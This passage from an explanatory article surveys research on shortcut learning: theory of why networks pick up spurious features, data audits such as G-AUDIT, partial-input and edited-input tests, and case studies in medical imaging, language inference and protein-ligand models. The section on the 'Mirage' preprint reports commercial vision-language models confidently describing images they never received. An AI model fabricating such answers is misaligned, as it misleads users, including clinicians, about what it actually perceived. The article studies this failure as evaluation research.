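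Linear models showed little of this bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, unlike in the worked example. The likely reason is that their features were noisy, so no boundary could separate the classes perfectly. Logistic regression then has a single best solution, and making a feature larger only makes its weight smaller. In the worked example a perfect boundary exists, and the sizes of the features affect which boundary training approaches and how quickly.

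Hermann and colleagues also derived mathematically that, among networks with one hidden layer, a common nonlinear kind has availability bias and linear networks don't. The derivation assumes very wide networks and little variation within each class, and it uses an approximation for the nonlinear case. It supports their claim that the bias comes from nonlinearity, but it doesn't show how large the bias will be in a particular network.

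### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel offers a way to calculate availability. For any two examples, this function measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In very wide networks it hardly changes during training, which makes the course of training predictable. The network's output can be split into independent patterns, known as eigenfunctions, each with a number called its eigenvalue. If the penalty is the squared difference between output and answer, the remaining error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to

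e^(−ηλt)

where η is the step size and t is the number of steps. Training therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

For the linear classifier in the worked example, with exceptions included, the two eigenvalues are about 16.8 and 0.18, so the classifier learns the leading pattern about 93 times as fast as the other. The leading pattern gives the spurious feature 4.4 times the weight of the core feature, so a classifier that had learned only that pattern would get every exception wrong.

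Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, proved a more general result for linear networks whose training data form clusters. Patterns that correspond to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. If most waterbirds are on water, for example, "waterbird on water" is a large cluster and the network learns its pattern early.

They also found that the advantage can outlast training. Suppose the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin. If a cluster contains a proportion π of the data, and σ² is the average variance within clusters, the final weight on its pattern is, ignoring the sign,

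π ÷ (σ² + π)

When the variance within clusters, σ², is 1, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and one with 5% gets 0.05. When σ² is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83. So when examples vary a lot within clusters, the imbalance persists no matter how long training continues.

Lim and colleagues proved that, when the output penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues is made very strong, a linear network learns the same boundary as it would with squared-error training. That boundary can still depend heavily on the larger clusters, which complicates the explanations based on the maximum margin. Limiting the margin may reduce reliance on a shortcut, but it will not always remove it.

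For a test on real images, the researchers used ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and the celebrity portraits. They looked at the network's mistakes and wrote by hand a simple rule that matched its answers better than the true labels did. On both datasets, this rule also fitted the leading patterns of the kernel better than the true labels did. The fit to the kernel is the informative result, because the researchers chose the rule to match the network's answers.

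The theory has acknowledged gaps. It assumes linear networks and simple clusters, and the result on learning speed also assumes infinite width. Moving a cluster's centre further from the origin raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight, so a large eigenvalue doesn't always mean a large influence after training. The measure can also miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates.

### Larger models and pretraining

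In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that, under certain conditions, larger networks rely more on the spurious feature, even though they have more room to learn both features. They trained models of different sizes with a loss that gave every group equal total weight, so the few waterbirds on land counted as much as the many on water.

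| Data | Model | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity portraits | Smallest network | 74.4% |
| Celebrity portraits | Networks large enough to fit all training images | below 40% |
| Waterbirds | Small model with 90 features | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | Models large enough to fit all training images | 57.6% at best |

Average accuracy improved with model size on both datasets. Sagawa and colleagues propose that a small model can't memorise the exceptions, so when the groups are weighted equally it must find a rule that works for every group. A large model can use the spurious feature for the majority and memorise the few examples that don't fit. Its training error is then zero, but memorising particular waterbirds on land doesn't help it classify new ones.

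The effect depends on three conditions. The first is the equal weighting, since with ordinary training worst-group accuracy was poor at every size. In simulations with 3,000 training examples, the majority groups also had to be much larger than the minority groups, and the spurious feature had to carry a clearer signal than the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group. The finding therefore applies to a particular combination of data and training method, and doesn't show that larger models are generally less reliable.

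More recent theory also covers ordinary training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* measures a model's reliance on a spurious feature by the covariance between the correct label and the model's output on a modified input. It then analyses linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and uses the results to calculate this reliance for nonlinear models with more parameters than examples. In this approach, the effect of model size cannot be separated from those of regularisation and how easy each feature is to learn.

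Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general collection of images, doesn't necessarily prevent the problem either. The ResNet-18 that Lim and colleagues tested was pretrained, and so was the network that supplied the features for the Waterbirds models in the table. Both networks are small by current standards, so these results don't show how much pretraining on a much larger scale would help.

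*200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) describes a study, published in *iScience* in September 2026, that compared people with more than 200 image-recognition networks. A team led by Biyu He of New York University separately altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture of objects. When only the overall shape remained, all the networks did worse than people. Texture predicts the object well in most photographs but can mislead, as with a hairless cat whose wrinkled skin resembles an elephant's. Voss writes that the researchers attribute the gap to how networks process images, not to a lack of data or scale. But the article gives no scores by network size, so it is better evidence that the gap is widespread than that larger networks won't close it.

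## Auditing the data before a model is trained

A spurious pattern is a property of the data, so developers can look for one before they train a model for the task. A feature can become a shortcut only if it helps predict the answer and the model can detect it in the input. For example, if one hospital has a higher rate of pneumonia but its X-rays look like those from other hospitals, a model that sees only the images cannot use the difference in rates.

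In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration introduced G-AUDIT, a method that measures both properties. *npj Digital Medicine* published it in 2026. Besides the inputs and their labels, G-AUDIT needs metadata on attributes such as the patient's age, the hospital or the camera. It scores each attribute on utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a network can read the attribute from the input.

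### Utility

Utility is the mutual information between an attribute A and the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label Y, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(Y | A) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once we know the attribute A.

In the Waterbirds training data, 23% of the images show waterbirds, so the uncertainty about the class is 0.78 bits. Knowing the background reduces this to 0.24 bits, and the difference of 0.54 bits is the background's utility. In the evenly split test data, its utility is 0.

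G-AUDIT adjusts its scores for chance agreement and rescales them, so that an unrelated attribute scores about 0 and one that always matches the label scores 1. Low scores can still matter, because a binary attribute that matches an evenly split label 63% of the time scores only about 0.05.

### Detectability

Detectability is the mutual information between an example's recorded attribute and a network's prediction of that attribute from the input. To get the predictions, the researchers divide the dataset into several parts, train a network on all but one, and apply it to the part they held back. They repeat this until every example has a prediction.

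When the attribute and the label are related, a network can predict the attribute just by recognising the label. If most malignant moles in a dataset came from one clinic, a network could guess the clinic by recognising malignancy, even if the clinic left no trace in the photographs. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with an imaginary mark in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method. They left the images unchanged but recorded the mark as present more often in malignant cases, and networks still predicted it much better than chance.

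G-AUDIT avoids the problem by training a separate network for each label. A network that sees only malignant cases cannot use malignancy to guess the clinic. This works when the answer affects the input, as a disease affects an image. But when the input affects the answer, as when injuries and illnesses lead to death, restricting the data to patients who died can create an association between two unrelated causes of death, just as the clinic's admission rule linked broken arms to pneumonia. In such cases, G-AUDIT trains one network on all labels together.

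To test whether the two scores predict harm, Pavlak and colleagues planted artefacts such as image compression in photographs of skin lesions. They varied the artefact and how strongly it was associated with malignancy, and the audit detected the artefact in 32 of the 36 combinations. The other four used very light compression, which had a negligible effect on networks trained to recognise malignancy.

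For the other artefacts, the experiments measured the effect on AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks malignant cases above benign ones. When the association reversed in the test data, AUC fell further for artefacts with higher utility. Among artefacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones tended to reduce AUC more, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. This is good evidence that the scores rank risks sensibly, although the artefacts were planted and real data contain several related attributes at once.

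### Estimating the worst case

Neither score has a natural threshold for alarm, so Drenkow and colleagues added an optional step that translates utility into a possible loss of AUC. It does require training models on the task, but only to calibrate the audit:

1. Add an artificial mark to the inputs, such as a watermark in a fixed position, so that it matches the label in every example.
2. Flip the mark in a random selection of examples, which lowers its utility, and train a model on the result. Repeat this for different levels of utility.
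3. Test each model on data where the mark accompanies the label as often as in training, and again on data where it always indicates the wrong label.

The difference between the two AUCs is the estimated worst-case loss for a real attribute with the same utility.

The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the model can detect the attribute perfectly and the association reverses completely. A trained model may rely on the core feature instead, and the association may only weaken after deployment. But the estimate covers one attribute at a time, so the combined loss from several could be larger.

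### Skin lesions

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to the training set of ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. The task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Of the 25,331 training images, they left out those with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
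| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's dimensions are medically unrelated to cancer, but they can reveal which camera or clinic produced the photograph. The researchers resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but networks could still infer the original height and width. For attributes with this much utility, the estimated worst-case drop was about 0.2 AUC, for example from 0.90 to 0.70.

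Skin colour was fairly detectable but carried almost no information about the label, so a model would gain little by using it as a shortcut. A model could still perform worse on some skin colours if the data contain few examples of them.

The ranking depends on the measure. By F1, a common classification score, the networks recognised sex (0.736) better than image width (0.510). Sex has only two values here, so guessing already scores well, while the researchers had sorted widths into many bins. Mutual information adjusted for chance is far higher for width than for sex.

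The table cannot show which attributes are spurious. Age, for example, has some utility, but it is also a real risk factor for skin cancer. For this reason, Pavlak and colleagues excluded age, sex and place on the body when they ranked possible spurious attributes in a related collection. The source of the images ranked first, ahead of skin colour and the rulers that doctors sometimes place beside a lesion.

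### Hospital records and intensive care

The second audit covered 5,201 passages from medical records, which people had labelled for stigmatising language about patients. The three tasks concerned doubts about a patient's credibility, remarks on compliance with treatment, and descriptions of appearance and demeanour. The attributes were the patient's race and sex and the author's clinical specialty.

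Specialty had more utility than race or sex for compliance and appearance, while all three attributes had low utility for credibility. An audit limited to the usual demographic attributes would have missed specialty's utility. But specialty was correlated with race and sex, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty could therefore still treat demographic groups differently.

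The third audit used 34,386 intensive care records, with 40 features from each patient's first day, to predict who would die. The most detectable attributes included missing measurements, such as temperature, and treatments, such as ventilation. This is partly trivial because those attributes were columns in the input. Utility is more informative here, and the estimated worst-case drop reached 0.2 AUC for some attributes. A missing measurement reflects what staff chose to record, which may differ at another hospital.

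All these audits depend on someone having recorded the relevant attribute. If a dataset has no column for rulers or chest tubes, G-AUDIT will not flag them unless they correlate with a recorded attribute.

### Partial-input tests

A partial-input test can reveal a spurious pattern without using metadata. Developers remove a part of the input that the task should require, then train or query a model on the rest. If the model does much better than guessing, the remaining part contains clues to the answer.

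This test became well known through natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise describes a situation, and the model must decide whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Nobody should be able to determine the correct label from the hypothesis alone.

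Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises. On SNLI, a large dataset built from photo captions, it labeled 67.0% of the test examples correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored between 52% and 54%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

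The clues came from the habits of the paid online workers who wrote the hypotheses. For each caption, they wrote one hypothesis per label, often using the same tricks. They made entailed sentences by replacing specific words with general ones, and neutral sentences by adding a reason or purpose. For contradictions, they used words like "nobody" or said that the people in the caption were asleep. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment for a caption about two dogs running through a field. Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of entailment.

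Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. In one dataset, the clue was apparently grammar. Its makers had replaced words automatically, and clumsy replacements produced ungrammatical sentences that were usually labeled "not entailed".

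A good score on partial input isn't always due to a spurious feature. In another of the ten datasets, the model scored 86.6%, while always choosing the most common label would score 65.4%. Some hypotheses in that dataset stated that a person or thing was sentient, and the model correctly accepted this for experts and rejected it for a campaign. That distinction also holds outside the dataset. The test shows that the answer can be predicted from part of the input, but the reason has to be investigated separately.

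### A statistical test for single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a way to find the individual words responsible, without training any model. They assume that in a language-understanding task no single word should indicate the label by itself. With three equally common labels, each should then accompany a given word a third of the time. For a word that occurs n times, and accompanies a particular label in a proportion p̂ of those cases, they calculate

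z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n)

where p₀ is the expected proportion, here 1/3. A large z means that chance is an unlikely explanation. SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so some would look suspicious by luck, and the researchers divided their 1% significance level by 28,000. The threshold for z is then about 5. A word that occurs 100 times must accompany one label about 57% of the time to exceed it, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough.

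Earlier searches ranked words only by how strongly they indicated a label, which favours rare words such as "nobody". The new test also flagged common words that were only weakly associated with a label. The words "for" and "to" had the highest z-scores for neutral sentences, plausibly because they introduce purposes.

Gardner and colleagues also calculated how large an imbalance selection can cause. Suppose "amazing" is equally likely in positive and negative examples, but the people compiling the data discard a negative example containing it with probability r. The proportion of positive examples among those with "amazing" then becomes

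1 ÷ (2 − r)

When r is 0.2, this is 56%, and more data collected in the same way only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

The assumption that every single-word association is spurious is debatable. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful clue if the only goal is to sort film reviews, but they object to it as a measure of whether a machine understands language. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that many words associated with a label, such as "not", also affect it, so changing the word can change the right answer. A word flagged by the test therefore needs to be checked against the intended use, just like an attribute flagged by G-AUDIT.

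### What a failed test proves

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that leading models relied heavily on these clues. They split the SNLI test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled each example correctly. Three models trained on both sentences scored 92% to 93% on the examples it had labeled correctly and 69% to 73% on the rest.

The second range is still about twice what guessing would give, which suggests that the models also used the premise. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this more directly by rewriting premises so that the right label changed but the clues in the hypothesis stayed. Models trained on both sentences could often follow the premise even when the clues pointed to a different label. A hypothesis-only model can use only the clues, so its success is evidence that the dataset contains them,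 not that a model trained on both sentences relies on them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also distinguishes between a clue being present and a model using it.

A dataset that passes the test can still contain spurious patterns. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some simple patterns, such as word overlap, can be visible only when both parts of the input are present. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model given only the hypothesis can't detect this overlap.

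A low score may also reflect the test model's training data. For *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, hypothesis-only models did worse on sentences written by experts than on those written by ordinary workers. The paper takes this as a sign that the experts' sentences contain fewer clues, but notes that the models were trained only on the workers' sentences and could have missed clues found only in the experts'.

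### Questions about missing images

Models that answer questions about images can be tested in a similar way, by leaving out the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues did this with commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Mirage* (2026), a Stanford University preprint. They first wrote 200 questions that required an image and sent them without one. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants all described visual details with no sign of doubt in more than 60% of cases on average. Asked about a chest X-ray, GPT-5 reported clear lungs. Another copy of GPT-5 judged whether each answer expressed uncertainty or mentioned that the image was missing.

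The researchers call such a description a mirage. To measure its effect on test results, they took six standard collections of questions about images or videos and compared accuracy with and without the visual material:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and reported average mirage scores of 70% to 80% for the models. All four date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. For three of the models and three of the collections, the preprint gives enough detail to work out both accuracies:

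| Collection | GPT-5.1, without / with | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without / with | Gemini 3 Pro, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

The mirage score does not correct for guessing. Questions in the two medical and scientific collections have five options, so guessing gives about 20% accuracy. Subtracting that from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies on MedXpertQA-MM lowers its mirage score from 67% to 52%. The effect is larger for another collection, VQA-RAD, where the questions have yes-or-no answers and guessing is right half the time.

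Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and collection, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. The counts in the table contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, where images added more accuracy than the model achieved without them. On all three collections, Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with images and worse without them, so the older model's reliance on text may poorly predict how much newer models rely on it.

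Models can score highly without images because some questions contain useful medical information in the text, and some have wrong options that are easy to rule out. The models may also have seen the test questions during training, since the collections are public. To make this less likely, the researchers used a small text-only model released about nine months before ReXVQA, a collection of questions about chest X-rays. They trained it on 100,000 of the collection's questions and answers, without any images. On held-out questions, it beat all the commercial models and scored on average more than 10% above radiologists. It had learned patterns in the collection's text, as the hypothesis-only models had learned the habits of SNLI's writers.

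The wording of the request also affects the result. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three collections they tested. They suspect that a model behaves differently when it assumes an image is present. A partial-input test that asks for a guess can therefore underestimate how much a model can infer from the text alone.

Every model in the table scored higher with images than without them, so these results don't show that the models ignore the images they receive, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that they do. The results do show that a high score on these collections is weak evidence of visual understanding. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) likewise argues that accuracy on medical image questions overstates visual reasoning.

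To repair the collections, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of the three models in the table had answered correctly without its image. This left about a quarter of each collection. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on what remained of MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter also removed questions that a model got right by luck, and it presumably kept many whose wording points to a wrong answer. The researchers therefore recommend using the filtered collections only to compare the models used to make them.

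## Testing a trained model on data that break the pattern

An audit of the data shows which shortcuts a model could learn, but developers have to test the trained model to find out whether it relies on one. The usual held-out test is little help because it normally contains the same spurious pattern as the training data. A useful test needs examples that do not follow the usual link between the spurious feature and the correct answer.

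### Underspecification

Two models with the same held-out score can work quite differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. The pairs of weights in the worked example were a small case of this.

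The researchers looked for the same thing in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number used to generate the starting weights and other random choices. The researchers tested every copy on altered versions of the held-out images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first been trained on another image collection.

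| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Researchers already knew that such images lower accuracy, but the large differences between copies were a new finding. Their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones for ResNet-50, and a copy's score on ordinary images showed no clear correlation with its score on the altered ones. If a spurious feature adds information in training, every well-trained copy should use it and fail in the same way. Copies that fail differently show that the training data did not favor one over another.

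Another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues measured reliance on a spurious feature, gender. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. Each copy's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's ratings. The researchers then had each copy compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". They checked whether the copy rated professions with more women in the United States as more similar to "a woman". That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the copies relied on gender to very different degrees. A test result therefore applies only to the copy tested, and developers who retrain a model need to test it again.

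Using established theory doesn't necessarily remove underspecification either. A standard process model of epidemics has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. We can therefore estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives the same early growth as β = 1.2 per day with D = 1 day. But 30% of the population would be infected at once at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with 1.5% in the second. Epidemiologists distinguish between such cases using other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus.

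### Scoring within subgroups

One way to separate a feature from the answer is to score the model only among examples that share the same value of that feature. The feature then cannot help the model choose between answers.

Suppose a model has to detect a mutation in the BRAF gene from microscope images of tumours. In an invented set of 1,000 tumours, 200 have microsatellite instability (MSI), a genetic fault that often occurs alongside BRAF mutations. The mutation is present in 100 of those 200 tumours and in 40 of the other 800. A model that recognised only MSI would have an AUC of 0.80 on the whole set. Its AUC would be 0.5 within each group, the same as guessing.

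*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in models that predict biomarkers, the molecular properties of a tumour that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally measure biomarkers directly, but predicting them from an image would be faster and cheaper. The study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested models on narrower groups, for example only on high-grade breast cancers or only on tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI).

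They also compared the models with a much simpler predictor, the grade that pathologists already give a tumour based on how abnormal its cells look. For some biomarkers, the grade alone scored about 75%, while the models scored just over 80%. A model could therefore get most of its score by recognising the grade, and its developers would not notice unless they made this comparison.

A fall in accuracy within a subgroup does not by itself prove that a model uses a shortcut, because the tumours in that subgroup, such as high-grade ones, may be harder to tell apart. Whether MSI is a spurious signal for BRAF mutations also depends on where doctors use the model. If the two occur together as often at the next hospital, average accuracy there may hold up, but the errors will be in patients whose tumours have only one of the two. Dawood and colleagues conclude that these models can't yet replace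 molecular tests, though doctors could use them with caution to decide which patients to test first.

Scoring within subgroups also misses any shortcut that still varies inside them. If tumours with BRAF mutations came mostly from one hospital, a model could predict the mutation by recognising that hospital's slides, which it could do just as well among tumours with MSI as in the whole set.

### Data from another site

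Developers can test a model on data from another site without first identifying a shortcut. They apply the finished model to examples that someone else collected, as Zech and colleagues did with the X-rays from Indiana, and compare its score on them with its score on the held-out data.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken the images of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a system of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). The images of infected patients came from a collection of 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites,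 and those of uninfected patients came from the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays.

They tested the networks on held-out images from those two sources, and then on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. On the Spanish images, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The researchers also trained networks on the Spanish images, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. Those networks did well on held-out Spanish images but poorly on the first dataset, so taking images of both groups from one region had not prevented the problem.

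Such a fall in performance can have causes other than shortcuts. X-rays that appear in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of disease than those of ordinary patients, which would make the Spanish images harder to classify. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The performance gap remained, and it also appeared in simpler models.

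A low score at one outside site is more informative than a high one, because a model can score well there if the shortcut still works, as it might with chest tubes. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at an unfamiliar hospital, which would help wherever more men than women test positive. The networks could also recognise whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from the front or the back. The difference between infected and uninfected patients' positions in the image was also similar in both datasets. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. They measured the half of the performance that disappeared, but inferred how much of the rest came from shortcuts.

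### Editing only the suspected feature

An edited-input test changes the suspected feature in an example while keeping the right answer the same. Testers then compare the model's output before and after the edit. Because both versions come from the same example, differences between patients or hospitals cannot explain the result.

DeGrave and colleagues took two X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it, and swapped their left/right markers. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first image and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and none lowered the odds as much in the first image, while only four raised them more in the second. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show that a marker can outweigh everything else in an X-ray but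 not how often it does.

The researchers also trained networks to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 look like those of infected patients, and the reverse. The converted images had medically plausible changes in the lungs, but many also had different markers and brightness at the edges. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the images to the class they had been converted to. Automatic edits like these can reveal a feature that nobody suspected, but they change several features at once, so they don't show how much each one affects the classification.

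Text is harder to edit because a small change can alter the meaning. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses language models for most of the work. One model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short function that returns true or false for any text. A statistical filter then keeps the patterns that tend to occur with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

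A screening test follows. Suppose the pattern is a negative word in the hypothesis, which accompanies the label "contradiction". The researchers take the examples that contain the pattern but have another correct label, and calculate

r = P(model answers "contradiction" | pattern present, correct label is not "contradiction")

If the model relies on the pattern, r should be higher than the corresponding rate for examples without the pattern. This test needs no edited text, but another feature that often occurs with negative words could also raise r.

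Patterns that pass the screening go on to the edited-input test. GPT-4o rewrites an example with as few changes as possible so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. The researchers then calculate

Δp = P(associated label | edited text) − P(associated label | original text)

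using the probabilities the tested model assigns. They conclude that the model relies on the pattern if Δp is on average below −0.03 and a statistical test rules out chance.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, after training them on the inference dataset MultiNLI. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical filter, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The results were the same for three random seeds, so the difference between the models is less likely to be an accident of training. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. An audit of the data alone would have ranked it as a serious risk because it multiplied the odds of one label by ten, but neither model relied on it.

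The researchers also tried the method on film reviews, where a model judges whether the reviewer liked the film. They could test 13 patterns across two datasets and found no reliance on any of them. They expected this, because words like "wonderful" express the opinion and so aren't spurious. The result fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others. An edit that keeps the opinion must leave or insert other words that express it, so a model that relied entirely on such words might also give the same answer after the edit.

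In a sample of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. The other six could make a model appear to rely on a pattern when it was correctly responding to a change in meaning. The method also removes several patterns together when they occur in the same text, so Δp can overstate the effect of each one. In tests of models that detect abusive comments, all ten patterns seemed to matter, but one no longer seemed to matter for BERT when the researchers removed it alone.

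A language model's shortcut can depend on sentence structure as well as on particular words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) concerns spurious correlations between a sentence's structure and its subject matter. If questions about geography usually have one structure and questions about medicine another, a model could use the structure to guess the subject. Deleting a single word would not expose this, so testers would need to change either the structure or the subject while keeping the other the same.

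### When theory fixes the right answer

The tests described so far require either new examples with known answers or edits that leave the original answer correct. In a domain with reliable theory, testers can also make edits that change the correct answer and use the theory to work out the new one.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, ran this kind of test on four models that predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together: AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. The small molecule, or ligand, such as a drug, sits in a pocket of the protein called the binding site, where electrical attraction and other forces hold it in place. A protein is a chain of amino acids, so researchers can change the pocket by replacing the amino acids that line it.

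The researchers started with a protein called CDK2 and its ligand ATP, a negatively charged molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven amino acids in CDK2 touch ATP, and the researchers made three versions of the protein with all eleven replaced. The first used glycine, the smallest amino acid, to remove most of the contacts. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky, to fill the pocket where ATP binds. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. To check what physics predicts, they simulated the forces between the atoms and measured how likely ATP was to stay bound.

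| Binding site | Simulated probability that ATP stays bound | Where the models placed ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 | All four in the pocket |
| Replaced with glycine | 0.42 | All four in the same pose |
| Replaced with phenylalanine | 0.00 | Two fully inside the pocket, the others still drawn to it |
| Replaced with dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | All four in the pocket |

The glycine test is less conclusive than the other two, because ATP still has a 42% chance of staying bound in the simulation. The other two tests show clear failures. In some predictions, atoms of the protein and ligand overlapped, which is physically impossible.

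CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the models might have memorised it. The researchers repeated the tests on MEK1, a protein bound to a drug-like molecule that was not in the training data. Three of the models kept the molecule in almost the same place after every alteration. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, had already failed on the unaltered protein.

Masters and colleagues then altered the binding sites of 285 proteins and tested AlphaFold3 on them. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed in the same position, whichever alteration the researchers made. A high confidence score did not rule out this error. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 78% matched the ligand's true position for unaltered proteins, and 42% to 52% still matched the original position after the alterations.

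Changing the ligand instead gave more mixed results. The researchers added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which weakens its bonds with the protein and makes it bulkier. In the simulations, the probability that glucose stayed bound was 0.91 without any methyl groups, 0.81 with one and 0.06 with two. AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the glucose out gradually, and Boltz-1 did so even more gradually. Chai-1 removed it after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in their simulations, glucose with one methyl group would probably still be bound, so Chai-1 seems to have removed it too early.

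The researchers attribute the failures to the similar sequences and known structures that most of these models receive from databases along with the protein's own sequence. After a few amino acids are replaced, the database search probably returns the same related proteins as before, so much of the input is unchanged. If they are right, the shortcut is the protein's resemblance to proteins whose ligands are known. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* supports this explanation with a benchmark on which the models' performance strongly correlated with how similar the test cases were to the training data.

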